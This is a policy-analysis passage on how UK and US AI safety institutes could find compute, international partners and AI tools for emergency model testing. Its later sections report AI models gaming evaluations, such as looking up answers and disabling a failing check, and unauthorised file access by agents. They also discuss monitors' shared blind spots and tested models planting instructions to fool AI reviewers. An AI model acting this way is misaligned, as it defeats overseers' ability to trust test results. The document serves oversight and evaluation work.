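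The founding members of the Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium were the White House science office, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, NASA, IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. They relied on a simple statement of intent rather than a formal contract. Under it, members would lend machines and experts free of charge, at their own risk and without liability to each other (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022, *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*).

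| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–12 March | IBM starts discussing the idea with other supercomputing specialists |
| 17 March | Gil approaches Kratsios |
| 22 March | Trump announces the consortium |
| 24 March | The first research proposal arrives |
| 26 March | The first project starts |
| 15 April | Researchers have sent in 50 proposals |
| 9 May | Researchers have sent in 100 proposals |
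| 15 May | 50 projects are running |

The COVID-19 HPC Consortium started with 330 petaflops of computing power, or 330 million billion calculations a second, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months* (2020). By November it had 600 petaflops and 43 members, including Japanese, Swiss, Swedish, Korean and British organisations. Brase and colleagues valued the machines, which included more than 50,000 graphics chips, at billions of dollars.

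### How the consortium matched projects to machines

The organisers did not have time to build an application system, so they adapted the online system that the National Science Foundation already used to handle nearly 2,000 requests for supercomputer time a year. A team at the University of Illinois made the changes in a few days. Proposals could be no longer than three pages and had to be for work expected to produce results within six months.

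A committee of scientists judged each proposal on its likely benefit, its feasibility, its need for a supercomputer, the team's experience, and the computing time required. A second committee, drawn from the organisations lending machines, then found a suitable machine for the project. Researchers could ask for a machine they already knew. They still had to sign the host's usual agreement. The organisers had expected this to be slow, but it typically took only a day or two because staff at each site prioritised these requests.

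By October 2021, reviewers had considered more than 180 proposals, and more than 100 projects were running or complete. Some examined the virus's structure or screened possible drugs, while others modelled how the disease spread. Nextgov's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium Shifts Focus to Patient Outcomes* (2020) mentions work on groups at risk of severe lung disease and a device that let several patients share a ventilator.

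The evidence that the consortium gave out computing time quickly is much stronger than the evidence of how much this helped patients. Most accounts of the results come from people who ran the consortium, and nobody can know which projects would have found computing time without it. In November 2020, the organisers shifted their focus to research that could quickly improve treatment, which suggests that they too wanted more practical results. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) concluded that working with the health and disaster agencies earlier could have greatly increased the consortium's impact on patient care.

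The consortium also had drawbacks. Staff took on a heavy extra workload, and some other science projects had to wait because machines had been diverted. Without formal agreements on intellectual property, members could support only open work that researchers would publish. The council thought this had made the consortium less useful to companies developing treatments.

### The planned computing reserve

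Leaders of the consortium argued for a permanent version in the Scientific American article *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*. In December 2020 the White House asked the public for ideas and received seven replies. In October 2021 the council published a plan for a reserve of government, university and company computers that the government could call on in any national emergency. The council compared the reserve with the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, the commercial airliners that the US military can use in a crisis.

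A small office would recruit members, agree terms with them in advance and write down what kind of event would activate the reserve. A separate federal body would approve each activation. The office would also hold at least one exercise a year so that the people who run the machines and those who would need them get to know each other.

The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the software to link the machines another $2 million. Spare capacity would be the expensive part, since the council estimated that each participating agency would have to spend 20% more on computing than it otherwise would. Agencies could use the extra machines for their own work in normal times, but in an emergency they would have to give up a much larger share of their systems.

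The reserve seems never to have got beyond the planning stage. Parashar (2022), who had helped to run the consortium and write the plan, was still presenting the reserve as a vision in July 2022. The timing was poor because the reserve would have needed money for a hypothetical emergency just as the pandemic was becoming less urgent.

Adding 20% to Isambard-AI would mean buying about 1,090 chips. On the earlier assumptions, they could run 68 copies of a trillion-parameter model, far more than AISI would need to investigate such a model. AISI would do better to ask for the right to use, say, 5% of the existing machine within a day of an emergency. That would cost nothing until AISI used it, and then other researchers would lose a small part of the machine for a few weeks.

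### What carries over to an AI emergency

Two of the consortium's methods would work well in an AI emergency. The institutes could agree now on a short form for requesting machine time and a small group to match requests to machines. They could also reuse the consortium's statement of intent, so that legal work doesn't delay the first week. Some of the right people are already in place, since Gil now runs the Genesis Mission and Kratsios has been helping to manage CAISI.

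Other parts of the consortium's approach would not suit an AI emergency. Its members lent machines for research that anyone could read, but an AI emergency might involve stolen weights, classified intelligence or an agent that acts against outsiders, as some did in AISI's July tests. A university supercomputer with hundreds of remote users would be a bad place to study a model like that. The council itself wrote that a reserve limited to open research would be inadequate for cybersecurity and protecting infrastructure.

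Older chips would be less useful as well. Many of the consortium's graphics chips had 16 gigabytes of memory, so an institute would need at least 63 of them just to hold the trillion-parameter model, compared with 11 of Isambard-AI's. Splitting a model across that many chips slows it down, so a reserve for AI emergencies would have to replace its machines every few years.

The suppliers would have conflicts of interest that were hardly a problem in 2020. Google was a founding member of the consortium and now makes Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft, also founding members, have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. An institute has to test a company's private model on whichever machines the company chooses, but it should not examine a stolen or open-weight model on a cloud service owned by the model's developer or a major investor in that developer. CAISI would do better to use the secure machines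 at the Department of Energy's weapons laboratories.

AI companies also want the government to own more compute. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 26 May 2026 to ask for "strategic compute", a ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and operators (Lehane, 2026). He compared it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil stock. He also cited a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI.

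OpenAI would gain from this, because the government would use much of the new hardware to run models like its own. Lehane wrote about defence and scientific research and did not mention testing. His comparison with oil is weak, since oil keeps for decades while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. But he is probably right that models improve in months while new computing capacity takes much longer to build, so a government that waits for an emergency to buy chips will get them too late.

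CAISI could prepare for the most likely cases for much less than $9 billion. Renting 64 modern chips for two weeks would cost about $108,000 at an invented price of $5 an hour each, and those chips could run four copies of the trillion-parameter model. CAISI would have somewhere to run an open-weight model in the first days of a crisis if it had a standby contract with a supplier that has no stake in the main developers, or if the Department of Energy replaced its "best effort" with a firm commitment. AISI needs the same kind of commitment for Isambard-AI.

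Both institutes should then test the arrangement at least once a year, as the council recommended for the national reserve. Staff could load the largest available open-weight model on the emergency machines without warning and time how long the first result takes. A delay of several days would probably come from an expired account, missing software or an unsigned form, all of which are easy to fix before an emergency.

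## Sharing staff and results between countries

An institute short of machines or people could ask a foreign partner to run some of its tests. Ten governments have a network they could use to make such requests. The AI institutes and offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

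The United States chaired the network at first. In December 2025 the UK became its coordinator, and the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The US was still listed as a member when the network met in Seoul in July 2026 (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

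On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and to keep them in a shared public repository. They agreed on less for emergencies, supporting rapid alerts about serious incidents but only recognising the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The US and five other members of the network did not sign. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Google did not.

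### How big the other members are

Governments announced the table's figures at different times, mostly when they set these bodies up, so the figures show only each body's rough scale. The last column describes what each body did in the network's third joint test, in 2025.

| Member | Staff or money | Part in the third joint test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, including regulators | Ran cyber tests |
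| Canada | C$50 million over five years | Translated and marked results; helped analyse the cyber tests |
| Japan | About 30 staff in late 2025, with a target of 200 | Marked results and checked others' marking |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the research centre that hosts it | Led and ran the tests on fraud and data leaks |
| South Korea | About 30 staff planned for 2025 | Ran extra tests with different settings and models |
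| France | Draws on the staff of four existing bodies | Supplied test tasks; ran a variation on its own machines |
| Australia | A$29.9 million to set up its institute | Ran its own tests; checked others' marking |

Canada's funding works out to about US$7 million a year, less than CAISI's $10 million. None of the other institutes has funding close to that of AISI, which Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls the world's best-funded government AI body. AISI would therefore give more help than it received in most emergencies. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work after it tested Mythos in April 2026 (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

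### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered cyber risks and how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), which does not list the US among the participants. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents without the US taking part. If members prepared these exercises one after another, the second took less than three months to prepare and the third about five. The full report on the third came out about six months after the test.

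*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK led the half on hacking. For Singapore's half, the organisers adapted tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones on fraud. Members then translated the tasks and the agents' simulated tools from English into eight other languages.

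Singapore ran two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of the nine languages, or 2,808 runs in all. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and Singapore sent the results to its partners with a marking guide. People from each institute then marked the runs in one to three languages. On average, the larger model behaved safely in about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one in about 23%, though each model tried each task only once in each language.

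The better of the two judges disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. The human markers treated the request as malicious, but the judges treated it as harmless. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which the human markers marked as a failure and some judges marked as a pass.

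The human markers also sometimes disagreed about whether it was safe to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. In doubtful cases, some chose pass or fail, while others chose not applicable. Translation added errors too, because someone might change a name in a task but not in the tool that the task relied on.

In an emergency, nine institutes that tested the same model could therefore give ministers nine different answers without any of them making a mistake. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing before testing begins on what counts as a pass for ambiguous tasks. The network should settle these definitions for its most likely emergencies now, because they require long discussions that nobody will have time for in the first week.

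### One institute running the tests for everyone

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's role in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models too. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any exercise, so a lack of money does not fully explain who ran the tests. Kenya designed new tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and its tools scored them.

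Adan and colleagues argue that an institute can take part in a test without gaining the ability to repeat it. They recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and a part of the exercise to lead.

A crisis makes this harder, because having one institute run everything is quicker. Its partners can still do much of the marking, since they need only the outputs. One person taking ten minutes per run would need about 59 working days to mark all 2,808 runs. Nine institutes with one marker each could finish in a little over a working week.

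The drawback is that a flaw in the lead institute's tools affects everyone's results. The automated judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and as Adan and colleagues point out, the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the tools. France's testers did catch a design flaw. The judges had to work out what type of task they were marking, although the organisers already knew, so the testers wrote a version of the instructions without that question.

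In an emergency, it would probably be best for two institutes to run the most important tests separately and for the others to mark the results. The hacking half of the third joint testing exercise was already closer to this, since three members ran tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

### The UK–US memorandum

The closest partnership in the network is between the British and American institutes. In April 2024 their governments signed a memorandum under which the institutes would develop common methods, share information about models, jointly test at least one public model and explore exchanging staff.

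Joint testing worked well at first. In late 2024 the US and UK institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published the results together. Each institute used its own hacking tests. The US institute found Claude slightly behind the best earlier model it had tried, at 32.5% against 35%, while the UK institute found it ahead on apprentice-level tasks, at 36% against 29%. Two sets of tests gave a fuller picture, but an official who needed a single answer would have had to find out why the results differed.

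Since then, cooperation has depended more on politics than on method. A technology agreement in September 2025 provided for staff exchanges between the institutes, but the US reportedly suspended it that December in a trade dispute. The institutes still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Two months later, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI.

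According to Mint, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, was by then also helping to manage CAISI, AISI's partner under the memorandum. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI or Anthropic (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*).

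The memorandum did not stop any of this. Joint work on open-weight Chinese models, which neither an American company nor the White House can withhold, seems to have lasted best.

### Five ways to pool capacity

The table lists the main ways of pooling capacity, from easiest to hardest. The times are estimates for a crisis in which both governments want to help.

| What countries share | Existing example | Main barrier | Time to start |
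|---|---|---|---|
| Test code | AISI's Inspect software | Some tests are dangerous to publish | Hours |
| Results | The repository promised in Paris | Company confidentiality and classification | Hours to days |
| Tasks | The three joint tests | Different mandates and definitions | Days |
| Staff | Exchanges that the UK and Canada are exploring | Citizenship and clearance | Weeks |
| An unreleased model | The joint tests of late 2024 | Company consent and export controls | Unpredictable |

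Sharing code is easy because much of it is already public. In an article for the network, Canada's institute argues for being open about methods but withholding sensitive details, such as biological or hacking test data. Publishing these details could help attackers, and developers might train models on them, which would make the tests useless. Network members could exchange such tests privately and agree in advance who may run them.

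Results are harder to share because companies often give an institute access on condition that it keeps some findings private. An agreement signed before a crisis could let AISI pass urgent warnings to named foreign officials without asking each time. Classified findings also need a secure route. Under a partnership renewed in October 2026, Britain and Canada will use the channels of Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the US, for sensitive reporting (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Six of the network's ten members are outside Five Eyes.

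Institutes' different mandates make it harder to divide tasks between them. The EU AI Office helps enforce a law under which the European Commission can fine developers, whereas AISI relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. A company might tell AISI less if it expected the findings to reach the EU AI Office. The institutes could avoid much of this problem by working together only on public models, or by showing the company what they planned to share.

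Staff on loan from another country face the same citizenship and clearance rules as staff hired directly. Export controls like those the US put on two Anthropic models in June 2026 could also keep a British guest researcher at CAISI from using the model she had come to test.

Sharing an unreleased model requires the most permissions, from the developer and, for American models, from the US government. Foreign partners should therefore plan to test models the public can use and leave unreleased ones to the country where the developer is based. This plan would leave a gap if an unreleased model caused the harm. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission. In a case like that, Australia's new institute could not have examined an unreleased model without the company's help.

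### Health and nuclear emergencies

The World Health Organization coordinates the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which it set up in 2000. More than 250 institutions belong to it, and they have sent more than 3,000 experts to outbreaks in over 100 countries. When a country needs help, WHO circulates a request and member institutions offer staff. The institutions usually keep paying their staff, while WHO covers travel.

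Those totals cover 25 years, so they average roughly 120 people a year, or one for every two member institutions. If ten AI institutes lent staff at the same rate, they would send about five people a year in total. A network like this can bring in a few specialists but can't double an institute's staff.

AI institutes could more directly copy a feature of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Response and Assistance Network. About 40 countries register the help they can offer in a nuclear or radiological emergency, including teams that can travel to the site and support from home, such as a laboratory that analyses samples sent to it. Most AI testing could be done from home, so a foreign institute could contribute without its staff needing visas, office space or building access.

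The nuclear network also relies on legal terms that governments agreed on long before they needed them. Under a 1986 convention, adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, a country asked for help must promptly say whether it can give it, though it may refuse. The convention also covers confidentiality, costs and liability. AISI and its partners have no equivalent, but they could write a short version without hiring more testing staff.

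### When every country needs help at once

The most serious objection to sharing staff and results is that a global crisis would hit every member at the same time, as happened in Europe in early 2020. In late February, Italy asked for masks through the European Union's civil protection scheme. At first no member state offered any, and France and Germany restricted exports of protective equipment. Doctors and nurses from Romania and Norway, which had less severe outbreaks, did go to hospitals in northern Italy under the same scheme, but they arrived in April, six weeks later than Italy needed help.

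AI emergencies could leave less room for that kind of staggering, because the same model is in use everywhere on the same day. Suppose nine partners could each spare three people in a normal month. If six agreed to help, the institute that asked would get 18 people. If the fault affected every country and only one partner agreed, it would get three.

The objection applies much more strongly to lending staff than to sharing results. A scientist who goes to London can't also work in Tokyo, but both governments can use the same test result. Suppose checking a fault in a public model takes 30 tests of five person-days each. An institute working alone would need 150 person-days, more than most members could supply in a fortnight. If ten institutes divided the tests and ran each test in two countries, each institute would need 30 person-days. If half of them dropped out, the rest would need only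 60 each.

A shared crisis therefore makes dividing the tests more valuable, if members trust each other's results. France's institute has written advice for the network on testing with limited resources, which would suit this plan. It advises evaluators to first identify the decision a test will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something.

Members could also split an emergency watch across time zones. In December, nine-to-five working days in Canberra, Singapore, London and Washington together cover all 24 hours, so nobody would need to work a night shift. Ottawa is in the same time zone as Washington, so the rota would still work if the US stayed out.

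## Using AI tools to do more with the same staff

Even with staff working shifts across four time zones, someone has to go through the test results, and AI tools can do some of that work at any hour. AISI and CAISI already use AI models to read their test records, and in an emergency an institute could run thousands of copies of these models at once. But people still do a large part of every evaluation, which limits how much AI tools can speed up the whole job.

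### What the tools do at each step

An evaluation has six steps. Staff write the tasks, build the setup in which a model attempts them, run the tests, read the records, judge what the results mean, and report them.

AISI's free platform, Inspect, automates most of the work of running tests. It is written in Python, a common programming language, and UK AISI's *Inspect AI* documentation lists ready-made parts for writing prompts, giving a model tools, holding long conversations with it and having a second model grade its answers. CAISI also uses Inspect, so each institute could run the other's tests without rebuilding them.

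Coding agents can help write tasks and build the setup, but they make mistakes that people would not. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that builds a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could see the name and change its behaviour, and a reviewer looking for ordinary human errors might not notice the problem.

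People still do most of the judging and reporting. An agent can draft a report, but an official deciding whether to switch off a power company's defences will want to ask a person how sure the institute is.

### Reading the transcripts

The transcript of a test run includes the instructions, the model's comments, every tool it used and the results. According to UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the institute's tests generate thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. The hypothetical crisis used earlier to estimate compute costs had 43,200 runs. If each transcript ran to 30 pages and a person needed two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25 people about a year.

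Skipping the transcripts is risky because a pass rate can be too high or too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a test in which agents handle airline customers. Because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, the test had understated the leading agents' reliability over five attempts by nearly 50%. The paper also cites a scoring bug that made one Claude model look 16% less capable than it was.

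CAISI found that some AI models' test scores were too high. In some of its hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 looked up the answer in solutions posted online. GPT-4o was supposed to freeze a server by exploiting a particular software flaw, but it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed a bug-fixing task by disabling the check that was failing. The automatic graders counted all of these as successes.

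CAISI found cases of cheating with a tool it describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three AI models each read a transcript alongside a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what does and doesn't count, and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts an average of 5 or more as a detection. Staff then checked by hand every successful case of cheating the tool flagged, though it may have missed others.

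CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises other testers to start with over-sensitive AI reviewers, because people can dismiss a false alarm but never see a case the reviewers miss. Staff should also keep their own verdicts to check later versions of the AI reviewers. To prevent cheating, CAISI also took its coding tests offline and limited internet access in its cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. Similar limits might have stopped some of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July 2026 incident, about eight months later.

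AISI and Meridian Labs, a software developer, built a free tool called Inspect Scout for the same kind of work. Its "scanners" search transcripts for refusals, tool errors or signs that a model has noticed it is being tested. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by staff from AISI, CAISI, METR and others, gives a worked example of why people still need to read samples. A model did surprisingly badly on hacking challenges, and people who read a few transcripts found that it was declining some steps as too dangerous. A scanner that searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only some of the refusals, because models refuse in many different ways.

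If AI readers flagged 2% of the 43,200 transcripts in the crisis example, staff would have 864 to check. At an hour each, that would take 108 person-days, and reading a random 300 of the others would take another 38. The 15 people CAISI might be able to spare would need nearly ten days to do both. If the 300 contained no missed cases, the share of unread transcripts with a missed case would probably be below 1%, but 1% would still be more than 400 transcripts.

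### Why a tenfold speed-up becomes 2.7

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a job goes when only part of it speeds up:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that tools automate (a different p from the one in the staffing model), and s is how many times faster they do it. If tools do 70% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes only 2.7 times faster, because people still do the other 30% at their usual speed. Infinitely fast tools would raise the overall speedup only to 3.3 times. Automating 90% of the work, still ten times faster, would raise it to 5.3 times, so an institute gains more from automating another step than from buying faster tools.

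Checking the tools' output takes time too. If checking the automated work took a fifth as long as doing it by hand, the speed-up would fall from 2.7 to about 2.

The table applies the same idea to an evaluation that takes 100 staff hours. All the hours are invented.

| Step | Hours without AI tools | Hours with them | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tasks | 25 | 15 | Choose the threats; check that the tasks fit them |
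| Build the setup | 20 | 6 | Look for leaks and faults |
| Run the tests | 5 | 2 | Deal with failed runs |
| Read transcripts | 30 | 6 | Check flagged runs and random samples |
| Judge the results | 10 | 10 | Decide what the scores mean |
| Report | 10 | 6 | Explain the uncertainty |
| **Total** | **100** | **45** | |

With AI tools, the evaluation goes 2.2 times faster. Judging's share of the hours rises from 10% to 22%, so the people who are good at it become the bottleneck.

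Faster work doesn't automatically give an institute surge capacity. If a director uses the saved hours to test more models, the team will be just as busy as before when a crisis begins. AI transcript reading is a partial exception, because an institute can buy more of it within hours if the supplier allows enough requests.

### What agents could and could not do in 2026

Agents did best on work that a computer can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train bad behaviour out of smaller models. The three worked at Anthropic, in its fellowship programme or at the University of California, Berkeley, so the company had an interest in the result.

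They chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts that get round safeguards. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the small model, checked the score and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on larger models. For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method.

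The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt and could not see their scores, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score.

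Much useful emergency work produces results that a program can check. For example, an agent could try thousands of prompts to find one that triggers a known fault, with a program checking each time whether the fault appeared. People would still have to define the fault and build the test.

Agents did much worse on questions whose answers could not be scored automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Researchers at Princeton University led the study, and the team included AISI staff, two of whom had helped write one of the two papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and separate computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded its work as they would a conference submission.

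They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected this. But the agents' judgement was poor: one planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and they finished with more than half their credit unspent. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

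Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Still, one agent made an error that would be dangerous in an investigation. After a few methods failed, it concluded that no method of that kind could work. An agent searching a power-grid model for a backdoor could make the same mistake, and officials might leave the model running as a result.

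The third weakness, too little human review, showed up in ordinary software work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers were at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and the company supplied data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code).

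Monthly pull requests per active developer took ten months to rise from 21.2 to 44.3. The main estimate is that AI itself raised output about 1.5 times, with an initial gain of about 12% that grew as each developer used the tools more. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using them.

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, though that measure would miss many kinds of error.

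An institute can't accept as much unread work, because a wrong test result could decide whether a dangerous model stays in use. The slow gains at the company also suggest that giving staff new AI tools in the first week of a crisis would help very little.

### Relying on the companies under test

Most of the best AI tools come from the companies whose models the institutes test, so a company's model might end up grading its own outputs or a rival's. Transcripts sent to a company's servers could also reveal how the tests work, or what a competitor's unreleased model can do, unless the contract prevents this.

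Institutes could lose access to these tools in a political dispute. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, US export controls took two Anthropic models offline, and the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. A similar order could easily cover an institute's everyday tools, though none of these measures was aimed at them. A team that relied on the tools for a 2.7-fold speed-up would immediately lose about 63% of its output, and more if its staff were out of practice at working without them.

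An AI tester may also have the same blind spots as the model it tests. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, argue that AI systems with the same weights, data or training tend to make related errors. Training on human approval can also leave mainly the errors that people find hardest to spot. They were writing about companies that use AI to check the safety of later AI systems, but an institute's AI reviewers have the same problem. In the Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed the methods and monitored them for cheating.

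If three AI reviewers each missed 20% of the cases where a tested model cheats, and their errors were independent, all three would miss the same case less than 1% of the time. But if 10% of those cases were undetectable to all three, adding similar reviewers would not bring the miss rate below 10%. The tested model could also write text into its transcript that instructs the reviewers to pass it.

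Staff can't send classified material to an ordinary commercial service. CAISI could ask to use the OpenAI models that the weapons laboratories run on their own supercomputer, but it would need cleared staff and the Department of Energy's agreement.

The running costs would be manageable for AISI but a heavier burden for CAISI. Near the end of the study, the software company spent $856 a month per developer on one AI tool. At that rate, the tool would cost about $1 million a year for 100 AISI staff, or 1.2% of AISI's budget. For 25 CAISI staff, it would cost $257,000, more than a third of the $680,000 CAISI might have for compute. Reading transcripts would cost less, at about $13,000 for all 43,200 if three AI reviewers each read 20,000 tokens per transcript at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens.

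### Backups and what they cost

The costs below use the same invented token price, a chip rental price of $5 an hour, and one hour of a person's time per transcript.

| Remedy | Main risk it reduces | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier reads every transcript | Lost access; one company's blind spots | $13,000 in the crisis example |
| An open-weight model on 16 rented chips | Lost access; confidential data | $27,000 a fortnight, or $700,000 a year |
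| 500 transcripts that people have labelled | Errors that AI reviewers share | 63 person-days |
| One working day a year on the backup tools | Loss of skill | 25 person-days for CAISI |

An institute would get the best value from using several suppliers. It could also bar each model from reviewing transcripts from its own developer's models. Staff would need to try the test instructions on each supplier's model beforehand, because wording that works well with one may work poorly with another.

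The labelled transcripts would show how often each reviewer is wrong. They should include some faults planted by staff, because a set containing only what AI reviewers flagged would leave out the faults they miss. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* can already compare a scanner's verdicts with human ones.

An open-weight model on the institute's own machines is the only one of these remedies that no supplier can switch off. Renting chips all year to run it would use up CAISI's whole compute budget, so a standby contract makes more sense. AISI could use its priority access to Isambard-AI. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which probably matters little for sorting transcripts.

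A bigger concern is that several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and part of CAISI's job is to check foreign models for backdoors. Keeping such a model offline would stop it from sending data out, but a hidden trigger could still change its verdicts. CAISI could instead use an older American model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and measure the loss in accuracy on the labelled transcripts.
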